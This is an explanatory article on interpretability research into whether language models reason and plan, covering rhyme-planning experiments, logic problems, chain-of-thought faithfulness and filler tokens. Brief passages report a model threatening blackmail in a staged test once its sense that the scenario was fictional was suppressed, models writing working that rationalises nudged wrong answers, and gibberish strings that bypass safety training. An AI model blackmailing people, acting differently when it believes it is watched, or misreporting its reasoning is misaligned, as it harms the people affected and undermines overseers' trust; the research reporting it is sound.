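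Nanda's team also found signs that Qwen represents what it is about to do. Tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean" often appeared in the readout after ambiguous sentences like "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." Qwen normally recognised the pun, but when the researchers pushed its activity away from those tokens, it praised the nutritional value of eggs. This evidence is preliminary, because the researchers picked the prompts and example responses by hand, and removing the tokens instead of pushing against them had little effect. If the finding holds up, Qwen's state here would be similar to the "doubled" state in the arithmetic problem, since both represent an operation the model goes on to carry out. Gurnee and colleagues made comparable swaps with planned rhymes and the choice to repeat or change an action.

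### Do the transitions follow logical form?

The fourth graded condition concerns the move from one step to the next. A model might go from "spider" to 8 because it has stored the number with the animal. Replacing "spider" with "ant" doesn't rule this out, since the model has a stored number for ants too. The arithmetic swaps are better evidence because they replaced the problem's actual first sum with 63, and the model drew the conclusion that follows from 63.

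Logic problems with arbitrary letters provide another test, because the letters have no familiar associations. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) used such problems in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In one example, A is true, B is false, and C is "not A or not B". The model has to say immediately whether C is true. C is true because B is false, and it would become false if B were true. The problems covered eleven kinds of logical rule. Some needed one step, while others required the model to work out an intermediate truth value first.

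The researchers tested four openly available models with about 8 to 14 billion parameters. To find out which parts of a problem mattered at which depth, they replaced the activity for each part with an average, layer by layer. The facts about A and B mattered mostly in the early layers, the logical expression in the middle layers and the final question in the late layers. This order stayed the same when the prompt gave the expression before the facts, so it depends at least partly on each part's role in the problem rather than its position in the text.

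In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues used activation patching to trace the truth values. They copied activity from the model's run on a problem into its run on a version with one changed fact, to see where this restored the original answer. Patching had the most effect at the tokens for the truth values in the early layers, then at the letters those values belonged to in the middle layers. They interpret this as the model looking up the value of each letter before it evaluates the expression, as anyone following the rules of logic would have to do.

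How far this supports the fourth condition depends partly on how well the models do the task. Qwen3-8B answered 87% of the original problems correctly when the facts came first, but 74% when the expression came first. The architecture explains some of the difficulty. A token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the model can't use the facts while processing an expression that comes before them. But the order doesn't change the logical form, so a procedure that fully respected logical form would give the same answer in both cases.

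The researchers analysed only pairs in which a model got both the original and the changed version right. Random guessing would achieve this on a quarter of pairs. With the facts first, Qwen3-8B got both right on 75% of pairs, Llama-3.1-8B on 38% and Mistral-7B on 35%. If each model solved some pairs and guessed both answers independently on the rest, luck would account for about a tenth of Qwen's successful pairs and more than half of Llama's and Mistral's. The Qwen results are therefore much better evidence of how a model works when it solves these problems.

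Even for Qwen, more than one procedure could produce the same map of where information matters. A model could look up the values of A and B correctly and then use a memorised table of common expressions. Swapping the intermediate truth value in a two-step problem would give stronger evidence. If the last step is "M or D", where M is the intermediate value, changing M from true to false inside the model should change the answer when D is false but not when D is true. A model that only associated a true M with a true answer would change its answer in both cases.

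The fourth condition therefore has partial support, mainly from one arithmetic problem and from the way Qwen handles meaningless letters. The story in which spiders have ten legs would be a more direct test. Replacing "spider" with "ant" while the model answers a question about the story should produce the answer 6, since nothing in the story changes how many legs ants have.

None of these experiments tests the fifth condition, that a model should treat its premises as reasons. A swap replaces one of the model's steps without giving it evidence that the old step was wrong. In the pairs of logic problems, the changed fact appears in a fresh run, so the model never has to give up a conclusion it has already reached. A suitable test would correct one of the facts after the model has worked out C. The internal state for C should then change only if C depended on that fact.

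## Do planning features show that a model plans?

The intermediate steps in a sum lead to the number that a model is about to write. Researchers have found other internal states that represent words a model won't write for some time, such as the rhyme at the end of a line of verse, and they often call these states plans. The name could cover three abilities. A model might predict the later word, which requires only that its activity already contains information about that word. It might commit to the word early, so that changing its activity at that point changes the ending. Or it might choose the words in between because they lead to the ending.

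A model plans in the ordinary sense when it chooses words because they lead to a later word, not when it only represents that later word in advance. A passenger may know that her train goes to Leeds, and may even have decided to go there, but she plans her journey when she picks a connection because it gets her to Leeds. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *What's the Plan?*. In their terms, forward planning creates an early representation of a later word, and backward planning uses that representation to produce the words leading up to the later word. They call planning successful only if the representation helps to cause the later word and if the words in between make that word more likely.

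### Rabbit, habit and green

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Circuit tracing suggested that the model had picked an ending and written towards it, rather than writing a sensible line and looking for a rhyme only at the end. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

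The researchers then intervened on these features. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with other rhymes much more often, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They could also get the model to end the line with "green", which neither rhymes nor fits the story, by injecting that feature. A model that looked for a rhyme with "grab it" only at the end of the line would not have chosen "green", so this is good evidence that the model commits to a word early.

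The "habit" line also differs in the middle, where it drops "like a starving", a phrase that suits a rabbit but not a habit. Backward planning would produce this change. However, a model can write a different line each time it runs, so a few changed lines don't show how often this happens. Maar and colleagues object that the 2025 evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, and that outsiders can't reproduce them.

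### The word before the rhyme

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a more precise version from 2026, which uses the J-lens. The first line was "The soldier marched into the night," and at the start of the second line the J-lens showed "fight". The model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the model wrote "morning" instead of "coming" and ended the line with "light".

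The change from "coming" to "morning" matters more than the change from "fight" to "light", because it shows that a state that stood for an unwritten word affected the choice of an earlier word. "Fight" and "light" both rhyme with "night", so a model that improvised the rhyme could have ended with either. If the swap had produced "the coming light", it would have shown only that a direction for "light" makes the model output "light", which is the effect the J-lens uses to find directions.

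The swap acted at every token position, so the example doesn't show when the model selected its rhyme. It may have selected "fight" at the start of the line or only just before it wrote "coming". Loose association is also possible. "Morning light" is a common phrase, and a state for "light" might make "morning" more likely just as it makes "sun" more likely, whether or not "morning" helps the line reach its ending.

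Some simple probability shows what separates the two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with no ending in mind would write "coming" 60% of the time and "morning" 10% of the time. Suppose also that the line would go on to end in "light" 5% of the time after "coming" and 70% of the time after "morning". By Bayes' rule, once the ending is known,

P(word | ending) is proportional to P(word) × P(ending | word).

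This gives 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 for "coming" and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for "morning". A good predictor that treats "light" as the known ending therefore favours "morning" by seven to three, because the line is more likely to end in "light" after "morning". It can do this without drafting several lines and comparing them. Training on text by human poets, who choose words with a rhyme in mind, could teach a model this preference. A model relying on a loose association would instead give more probability to words related to "light", even when they made that ending less likely. To tell the two apart, researchers have to measure whether the earlier words make the ending more likely.

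### Testing 23 models

Maar and colleagues did this for 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They collected 1,050 opening lines in ten groups, each with its own rhyme, such as "-ing" or "-ight". To push a model from one rhyme to another, they added the following to its activity at a single token near the end of the first line:

1.5 × (average activity for "-ight" lines − average activity for "-ing" lines).

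Given the opening line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B, a Google model, normally continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers pushed it towards a rhyme in "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two continuations diverge after "above", several words before the rhyme.

Next, the researchers deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, and had the same model fill in that word. A model given only "And stood for years, enduring every" has no sign that it is completing a rhyme. If it still tends to choose a word with the original rhyme, such as "trick", the earlier words in the line must be making that rhyme more likely. All 23 models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. The researchers estimated chance from how often that rhyme turned up after lines written for other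 rhymes.

A shared topic might explain part of that result, since a first line about birds could lead to a second line about birds, which might then suggest "sing". But when the researchers pushed a model towards a new rhyme, its second lines led to that rhyme about as reliably as its ordinary second lines led to theirs. The first lines had not changed, so their topics can't explain the shift. This supports the claim that the models choose earlier words because they lead to the ending, and the evidence covers many more lines than the "morning light" example.

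A second test used questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart". In all 23 models, pushing the model towards "heart" at the question mark made "an" less common in its answers and "a" more common. "An" is not related to eyes by topic, so the only reason to write it is the word that comes next. But this plan extends only one word ahead. In a small further experiment with a harder kind of question, Gemma3 27B showed signs of planning several tokens ahead, because the planned answer also affected whether it used a singular or plural verb.

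Planning was weaker in smaller models and stronger in models further trained to follow instructions. Maar and colleagues say this agrees with work by Hanna and Ameisen (2026). So planning doesn't seem to require a very large model, although it improves with size.

In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads carried most of the rhyme information to later words. In one couplet, the model scored the start of its usual ending, "every trick", 2.6 points higher than the start of "sun and rain". Pushing the model towards the rhyme "-ain" shifted the scores by 8.08 points in favour of "sun and rain", enough to reverse the preference. Changing only the two heads shifted them by 7.21 points, or 89% of the full effect. Across four couplets, this share ranged from 59% to 93%. The heads made a large difference only at certain words, usually near the end of the line, and they contributed little to answering questions.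 The model seems to have separate circuits for planning rhymes and planning answers.

### Where the rhyme is kept

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) reaches a more sceptical conclusion. It tests whether 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters, store the coming rhyme at the line break and then use the stored information.

They first trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyme that a model would write, which came on average about eight tokens after the line break. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break did clearly better than probes at the first word of the new line. In ordinary prose, a probe predicting the token eight positions ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. So the large models already had information about the coming rhyme at the line break, and it was there because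 the task was to write a rhyming couplet.

Ma and Rui then tested whether the models used it. They ran each model on pairs of prompts such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and "She felt a sudden sense of fear,". They copied the activity at one token from the second run into the first and checked whether the new line rhymed with "fear", as "and hoped that someone would appear" does. The table gives the share of lines that rhymed with the other prompt when the researchers copied the activity at every layer at once.

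| Model | Activity copied at the rhyme word | Activity copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

The high numbers for the rhyme word are expected because replacing all the activity at "fright" with the activity at "fear" is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt. The line break is more informative, and it mattered only in Gemma-3-27B. In that model, the rhyme word lost most of its influence around layer 30, as the line break's influence grew. Five attention heads accounted for about 90% of the effect at the line break, while randomly chosen heads accounted for none. In the big Qwen and Llama models, the probes had found real information, but it had almost no effect on the rhyme.

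Maar and colleagues' measurements mostly agree with this finding, although their claim that all 23 of their models plan appears to conflict with it. The two papers differ over what would count as a plan. Maar and colleagues also found that pushing on the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, and their results for the other models come from pushing on the rhyme word.

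A model can plan a rhyme without storing it at the line break. It could look back at "fright" before each new word and choose the new word because it leads to a rhyme. Ma and Rui scored only the final rhyme, so their experiment doesn't test whether the earlier words led up to it. The negative results for Qwen and Llama are therefore evidence against a stored decision, not against planning. The positive result for Gemma-3-27B shows early commitment to a rhyme, but it rests on only five pairs of prompts, and the researchers acknowledge that the stored rhyme might have an effect only when someone inserts it artificially.

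### Looking ahead in chess and Sokoban

A couplet can end well in many ways, so nobody can say which word a model should have been aiming for. But in a game with fixed rules, researchers can work out which later move justifies the current one. In a chess example that Ma and Rui mention, Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the neural network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, without the program's usual search through possible continuations. On its own, the network proposes a move in a single pass.

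Jenner and colleagues found that the network's activity on the squares of certain future moves was unusually important for its choice of the current move. Some attention heads carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. In positions where the network favored a single line of play, a probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. A chess move can be terrible unless a particular follow-up is available, so these findings are strong evidence that the network chose the first move partly because of the later one.

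In 2025, Bush and colleagues studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a wrong push can make a level impossible. The agent had learned by trial and error, without a built-in planning procedure. The researchers used probes to read the agent's intended routes for itself and the boxes from its internal activity, and editing those routes changed what it did. Extra computing time helped the agent solve levels, and it formed plans in a way that resembled searching forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time.

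The rhyme experiments show nothing like that search. A model that treats its ending as known can favour words that suit it without comparing alternative lines, as in the calculation with "morning". Researchers could test whether a language model compares endings by blocking the best route to one. A model that compares endings should then look for another route or give up that ending.

The chess result weakens one general argument against unwritten planning. Kambhampati and colleagues have argued that a system that takes constant time to produce each token can't be doing principled reasoning, and Maar and colleagues observe that the argument would apply to unwritten planning too. Leela's network also does a fixed amount of computing for each move, yet it looks ahead. The fixed amount limits how far a network can look ahead in one pass, but it doesn't rule out looking ahead.

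### Repeat or switch

A plan can also consist of a strategy. In another 2026 experiment from the J-lens paper, the prompt listed a series of past choices between A and B, ending in A, followed by a statement that the latest outcome had made the model either happy or sad. The model had to consider whether to repeat its last choice or switch, and answer with a single letter. It chose A when the statement said "happy" and B when it said "sad".

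Each prompt contained both strategies, but at the end of the prompt the J-lens strongly showed only the one that suited the outcome. It gave "repeat" and "continuation" in the happy case, and "switch" and "change" in the sad case. When the researchers replaced each prompt's strategy with the other's, the choices reversed, to B for the happy prompt and A for the sad one.

The model apparently selected a strategy first and then the letter that carried it out. The strategy is an intermediate step between the outcome and the answer, much like "doubled" in the arithmetic problem. This isn't backward planning, because the model wrote only one letter and had no earlier action to choose. The example also doesn't show whether the swapped state means "switch" or only favours the letter B. Testing the model on a past series that ended in B would distinguish the two, because switching would then mean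 choosing A.

### Williams's five conditions

People who plan usually have intentions, and the philosopher Iwan Williams has asked whether language models have anything similar. He discusses five conditions in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast interview *Iwan Williams*, drawing partly on the work of the philosopher of action Michael Bratman.

| Condition | In a person | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
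| Directive function | An intention to put beer in the fridge changes the fridge, while a belief about the beer has to match it | Injecting "green" makes the line end in "green" |
| Distant outcomes | Someone can intend to retire decades from now | Some states concern words at least ten tokens ahead |
| Abstraction | An intention to get a well-paid job doesn't specify the job | One state makes a model give the opposite of whatever word it reads |
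| Commitment | An intention settles a choice between conflicting desires | "Rabbit" and "habit" are active together |
| A wider economy of plans | Planning a holiday leads to buying tickets and rules out other trips | The planned rhyme affects the words before it |

The state that produces opposites comes from work by Todd and colleagues on function vectors. They gave models pairs such as "rich, poor" and "young, old", and extracted a state that represented the task. When they inserted that state into a model reading only the word "common", the model answered "rare". Williams thinks the evidence for distance and abstraction is fairly strong, though ten tokens is a much shorter span than a plan for retirement covers. The other conditions are harder to judge.

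It is hard to show that a state has a directive function, because a language model is a predictor. A state that means "this line will end in 'rabbit'" and a state that means "end this line in 'rabbit'" would lead to the same text when the model is writing. Williams adds that a state's function can mean what it does or what training selected it for. In a model trained only to predict other people's text, training may have selected the "rabbit" state because it made good predictions, and its effect on how the model's own lines end could be a side effect.

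Ward (2026) argues that directive representations help to explain how a system reaches an outcome when conditions vary. That suggests an experiment in which a person takes over after the line break and writes "His hunger was a", which suits "habit" better than "rabbit". If the model's state is a prediction, it should change to "habit". If it works like an intention, the model should try another way to end the line with "rabbit", perhaps "His hunger was a match for any rabbit".

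Williams thinks commitment is the condition that models come furthest from meeting. On the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, he points out that features for several possible endings are active at once, and each seems to influence the line. The model then produces probabilities, and a random draw picks the word. He concludes that these states bias the outcome but don't determine it. The results for Qwen and Llama also suggest a lack of commitment, since those models seem to keep drawing on the rhyme word instead of storing a decision.

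Friedman and Duede reply that people keep a Plan B in mind too, and often carry out their first plan in a way that leaves the alternative open. When researchers suppressed "rabbit", "habit" rose, which does look like a fallback taking over. But a fallback shouldn't have much effect while the first plan is going well. If suppressing "habit" in an ordinary run changed the words leading up to "rabbit", both candidates would be shaping the line, which is not how a person's Plan B works. The text itself may supply some of the missing commitment, because "habit" no longer fits once the model has written "His hunger was like a starving".

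Williams finds some evidence in the rhyme circuit for a wider system of plans, in which one aim leads to a more specific one, as planning a holiday leads to planning a booking. A feature for producing a rhyme activates features for "rabbit" and other words that would complete the rhyme, and the "rabbit" feature then affects the words leading up to it. Human intentions also rule out competing ones, but these features do so only weakly.

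### Is one word enough for a plan?

A single stored word such as "rabbit" is at most a goal, without the several ordered steps one might expect in a plan. A model that stored the word and then wrote whatever came next would not be planning. But people rarely have every step in mind when they act on a plan. Someone who sets out for a restaurant may decide on each turn as she comes to it, and she still has a plan if she chooses the turns because they lead to the restaurant. Maar and colleagues make a related comparison with speech, in which people plan ahead despite their limited capacity for planning in general.

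By this standard, the tests on 23 models justify saying that models plan short stretches of text, in a modest sense of "plan". They don't support the idea that a model drafts a paragraph in advance, weighs several endings or pursues a goal from one conversation to the next.

Planning can even be evidence against reasoning. Maar and colleagues cite work by Turpin and colleagues (2023), who nudged models towards wrong answers and found that the models often wrote working that justified those answers. Maar and colleagues treat this as unwritten planning, because the model must have selected the answer before it wrote the steps. If it chose the steps because they led to that answer, it was planning in the same sense as when it wrote "morning" to get to "light". But the answer didn't depend on the steps, and it would have to if the model had reached it by reasoning through them. A mathematician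 may also work backwards from a theorem she hopes to prove, but she gives it up if she finds that no valid steps lead to it.

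## Does the word "reasoning" project human habits onto models?

Whether a stored rhyme counts as a plan depends partly on what the word "plan" implies, and AI researchers have argued about borrowed words like this for fifty years. In his 1976 paper *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that his colleagues gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", which he called wishful mnemonics. A programmer who labels the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needed to show, and may mislead a lot of people, "most prominently himself" (quoted in Quanta Magazine). McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince someone that G0034 implements part of understanding.

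### Renaming a finding

Anthropic's arithmetic experiment, in which Sonnet 4.5 solved (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, can be described with or without mental words. In mental words, the model worked out 21 in its head, thought of doubling it and then added 7. Without them, two internal states, G0034 and G0035, became active as the model processed the problem. Replacing G0034 with the direction for "63" made 133 the most likely output, and replacing G0035 with it made 70 the most likely.

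The second version omits little, but it doesn't explain why the outputs were 133 and 70. We can easily fix that by adding that later layers double the number G0034 stands for and add 7 to the number G0035 stands for, which are exactly the descriptions the swaps tested. Adding "in its head" or "thought" doesn't let us predict anything more. On the thinnest accounts of reasoning, "reasoned" also adds nothing to the description of the steps, but on Boghossian's account it adds that the model took its premises to support its conclusion, which no swap has tested.

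More is lost by restating the claim that Sonnet 4.5 suspected a trick in the staged blackmail test. The restatement is that directions for "fake" and "fictional" were active, and that the model threatened blackmail in some runs when researchers suppressed these and related patterns. A person who suspects a trick also looks for further signs of one, and stops suspecting it if she gets good evidence that the situation is real. The suppression experiment tested neither behavior, so saying "suspected" implies testable predictions that go beyond it.

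### The case against "thinking" in text

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) revive McDermott's complaint and apply it to the chain of thought in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Developers usually train a reasoning model by letting it write a chain of thought and an answer, and rewarding it if the answer is right. An invalid derivation that ends in the right answer therefore earns the same reward as a valid one. The chain of thought still sounds like a person thinking aloud, with phrases like "hmm" and "wait a minute", because models learn to write from people.

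DeepSeek highlighted an "aha" in the output of its reasoning model R1, as if the model had had a sudden insight. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that people say "aha" when something has changed in their minds, whereas the model's next forward pass differs from the previous one only in that its input has one more token.

They also think the text's human appearance does harm. An earlier version of R1 mixed English and Chinese in its chains of thought, and retraining it to write readable English made its answers less accurate. In an experiment by members of the group, people who could not check an answer themselves trusted it more after seeing a chain of thought or a summary of one, whether or not the answer was right. The length of the text can also mislead. A model trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long chains for a grid with no walls in the way, which needs hardly any searching.

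What the text does instead, Kambhampati suggests, is to help with approximate retrieval from the training data. He told Quanta Magazine that this lies somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching, and he compared it to mumbling words to jog one's memory. The words needn't be true as long as they bring something useful to mind. The position paper expresses a related idea as an inequality. For a task T, there may be some extra text A such that

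P(the model solves T, given T and A) > P(the model solves T, given T alone),

and training may teach the model to write such text for itself. Nothing here requires A to make sense to a human reader. Strings of gibberish can already get models to ignore their safety training, so text can steer a model without meaning anything to people.

Kambhampati and colleagues take a more modest position than their paper's title suggests. They accept that a chain of thought may sometimes make sense as reasoning, but they think users can't rely on it, and they don't object to research into how the text helps the model. The idea of approximate retrieval is vaguer. Kambhampati places it between reasoning and pattern matching, so a great many results would be compatible with it. It does suggest one fairly clear prediction, that irrelevant text of a familiar kind could help the model about as much as correct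 intermediate steps.

### A search log from the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested something close to that prediction in *Beyond Semantics*. They used mazes on a 30 by 30 grid and the steps of a standard search algorithm, A*, because a program can check those steps line by line, whereas steps in ordinary prose are hard to mark as right or wrong.

A* gives each cell n that it reaches a score,

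f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g is the number of moves from the start and h is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. From cell (1, 3) to a goal at (2, 5), for example, h is 1 + 2 = 3. The algorithm always continues from the cell with the lowest score, and it logs each cell as it adds it to its list and again when it has dealt with it.

The researchers trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some learned from each maze, its search log and the correct route. Others got the correct route but a log from a different maze, and a third group got no log. The table shows the percentage of new mazes that each model solved.

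| Training text | Same type of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Open, cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze and route only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| With the correct log | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| With a log from another maze | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 |

The model trained on mismatched logs never wrote a valid log for a maze it solved. After further training that rewarded correct routes, it solved 99.5% of mazes of the familiar type, compared with 89.6% for the model trained on correct logs. In a second pair of models, trained on cave-like mazes, the same further training raised the correct-log model's accuracy from 56% to 89%, but the share of its correct routes that came with a valid log fell from 81% to 43%.

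So these models didn't need meaningful logs to benefit from writing them. Performance dipped when only some of the training logs were mismatched, so the researchers think the logs' consistency matters more than their correctness. Still, training on correct logs did affect what the model wrote. About 98% of its right answers on the familiar mazes came with a valid log, but this fell as low as 52% in a separate test with longer searches than any in training.

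The result counts against reading the log as the model's working, but it doesn't suggest that the model does little internal computation. A maze of the familiar type has only one direct route from start to goal. A model that writes a search log unrelated to the maze and then gives a correct route must have worked out the route from the maze's description, through internal computation that the log doesn't describe. That computation could be a derivation or some cruder form of matching, and measuring the text can't show which.

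### Dots instead of words

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) replaced the chain of thought with text that has no content at all, a row of dots. They gave a small transformer a list of number pairs and asked whether any three add up to 00 when each digit is added separately and carries are ignored. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the answer is yes, because the first digits of the last three add up to 10, as do the second digits, and ignoring the carry leaves 0 in each place. The transformer couldn't learn the task when it had to answer immediately, even with five times as much training, but it reached 100% accuracy with dots before the answer. With dots, it also reached 94% on a second task.

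The dots help because each one gives the model another position at which to compute. With twelve entries there are 220 possible triples but only 66 pairs. At each dot, the model could add one pair in one layer and, in the next layer, look for a third entry that completes it. The final position could then check whether such an entry was found at any dot.

All this happens in parallel. A result that reaches the last layer at one dot can't go back to the first layer at the next, as a written result can, so dots don't allow the long sequences of dependent steps that a chain of thought does. Pfau and colleagues also had to train their model on suitable worked examples before it could use the dots, and the commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from them.

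By 2026, some large models answered more accurately when given filler dots, without any special training to use them. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested two openly available models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task gave a chain of equations, such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and asked for 3da − 79, which can be worked out in four steps (102, 81, 243 and 164). With dots or similar filler between the question and the answer, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 31% to 61%, and Kimi's from 18% to 36%.

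The researchers then examined the internal activity at the dots with the logit lens and found the intermediate values there. When DeepSeek had to recall and add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When it got the answer wrong, both numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not.

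To test whether the answer depended on this activity, Brauer and colleagues copied the stored activity at the dots from one problem into another with the same arithmetic but a different middle value. The first problem's answer typically rose from 236th to 15th in the second problem's ranking of possible outputs, and in 6% of cases it became the answer. Most of the other changes only spoiled the original answer. The effect was much less complete than that of the successful J-lens swaps, so the model probably has other routes to the answer, but the activity at the dots clearly carries specific values that the model uses.

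That result also reveals a gap in the argument about "aha". The input to the next forward pass differs from the previous one only by a token, but the model can also use the internal activity it computed at earlier positions. Every dot is the same token, yet changing the activity at the dots' positions changed the answer. An "aha" could therefore follow a real change in what the model had computed, although the word alone is poor evidence of one.

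### Written steps with little effect

Dots and swapped logs are unusual, and most chains of thought consist of relevant prose. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much each step in ordinary mathematical working affects the answer. They changed the numbers in a step slightly, cut the text off after it and made the model answer at once. They did this with the earlier steps intact and again with the numbers in those steps changed too. If p is the probability of the answer that the model gives after its full chain of thought, the score of a step is

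½ ( |p(step intact) − p(step changed)|<sub>earlier steps intact</sub> + |p(step intact) − p(step changed)|<sub>earlier steps changed</sub> ).

Suppose that changing a step lowers p from 0.95 to 0.94 when the earlier steps are intact, but from 0.40 to 0.10 when they aren't. The score is then (0.01 + 0.30) / 2, or 0.155. The second term raises the score of a step that the model could use even though it didn't strictly need it.

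On a standard set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored almost nothing (0.005 or less), as did about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's steps and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. In some of these steps, the model appeared to check its own work. Nemotron kept most of its accuracy after the lowest-scoring half of the steps was deleted, but deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

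A low score has several possible explanations. The model may have computed the answer before it wrote the step, or it may have detected that the changed number was wrong and ignored it, as a careful reader would. The step might also matter only later. A false start in a proof has no effect on an answer given right after it, but it can lead to the idea that works. Zhao and colleagues partly address this last possibility. They trained a smaller Nemotron model on chains of thought with the low-scoring half removed, and it then used 488 tokens per problem instead of 732, with the same 88% accuracy. The model could therefore at least learn to do without writing many of the low-scoring steps.

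For some steps, changing a number slightly made a large difference, which should rarely happen if the text only prompted the model to recall something it had learned. Nadgir and colleagues found the same kind of dependence when models went on to solve an inserted equation. These findings fit the suggestion in *State over Tokens* (2025) that tokens carry the state of a computation from one forward pass to the next. The paper also warns against assuming that this state is what the English words mean. A token can carry a number that the model needs, or mark the model's place in a procedure, even if the sentence around it has no effect.

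Zhao and colleagues call the high-scoring steps "true thinking" and the low-scoring ones "decorative thinking". These are also wishful names by McDermott's test. They measured whether changing the numbers in a step changes the answer, so a model that blindly copied a wrong number from its working would get a high "true thinking" score.

None of these experiments justifies inferring the model's internal process directly from the text. Even when the answer depends on a written step, the model may use that step differently than a human reader would.

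### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

Other critics have focused on wrong answers. In 2025, Apple researchers called these models' reasoning an "Illusion of Thinking" and reported that their accuracy collapsed completely under surprisingly simple conditions. Tal Linzen's laboratory at New York University published similar results. Kambhampati thinks that the Apple paper found the models' "inference horizon", the number of steps their training enables them to follow, and that newer models have extended it unevenly.

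Bubeck, of OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results were wrong. He attributed them to a training quirk in now-obsolete models and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. Apple did not make its researchers available for an interview. Bubeck's reply is a good answer to the argument that models can't reason because they fail at simple puzzles. Some models now solve open problems in mathematics, so the 2025 failures are a poor guide to current abilities. But his reply doesn't address the maze experiment or Zhao's scores, which concern how models arrive at right answers. Zhao's models also include recent ones, such as Kimi-K2.6.

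The strongest commercial models may write more faithful chains of thought, but outsiders can't check because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep the raw text private. Bubeck said that OpenAI had released the chain of thought behind its proof on the unit distance problem, and that the model reasons as a human would. But the company released a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model. Rewriting would remove the kind of oddity that this dispute is about.

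### "Global workspace" as a test case

Researchers borrow human terms for a model's internal structures as well as for its text. Anthropic calls the J-space a global workspace, after a theory of the human mind proposed by Bernard Baars and developed further by neuroscientists including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache. According to the theory, specialised, unconscious processors do most of the brain's work. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all the processors, and a person can then report it, keep it in mind and combine it with other thoughts. The theory holds that this is all it means to be conscious of something, so calling the J-space a global workspace suggests that the model is conscious.

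In the collection of commentaries by Dehaene and colleagues, Dehaene and Naccache list several similarities as well as differences. Among the similarities, a model can report what is in the J-space, and the J-space has limited capacity. Many parts of the network read from it and write to it, and different tasks can use the same contents. The J-space also matters more for deliberate tasks than for automatic ones.

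| | Human workspace | J-space |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Sudden and all-or-nothing, which the theory calls ignition | Becomes all-or-nothing for ambiguous input, but nobody has fully demonstrated ignition |
| Capacity | Three or four items in working memory by most estimates | About 25 directions, which may amount to some six distinct ideas |
| Physical basis | Probably special neurons with long connections | Directions in units that also carry other information |
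| Activity over time | Loops in the brain sustain it | One pass through the layers, although the written text feeds back into later passes |
| Self | A body and lasting memories of events | No body, and no lasting memory of a conversation |

The first similarity is less impressive than it looks, because Anthropic found the J-space by searching for directions that make the model say particular words. The discovery was that the model also uses many of these directions for other things. In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, ask how far that discovery justifies the name. They separate three claims. The weakest is that some of the model's representations are available for report and flexible use. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and where it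 goes. The strongest is that the stream has the full structure the theory describes, including specialised modules and a bottleneck between them.

Butlin and his co-authors find strong evidence for the weakest claim and only signs of the second. In a deliberately artificial example, they suggest that some representations could be available because they are useful in arithmetic and others because they are useful in creative writing, with little connection between the two groups. The J-lens would still pick up both groups, since it selects directions that have large effects. Anthropic did find attention heads that copy J-space contents especially well, but the scores are averages, so each head might copy only part of the contents. The capacity limit is also uncertain, because the lens misses any concept that isn't a single token. Even so, Butlin and his co-authors don't object to the term "global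 workspace".

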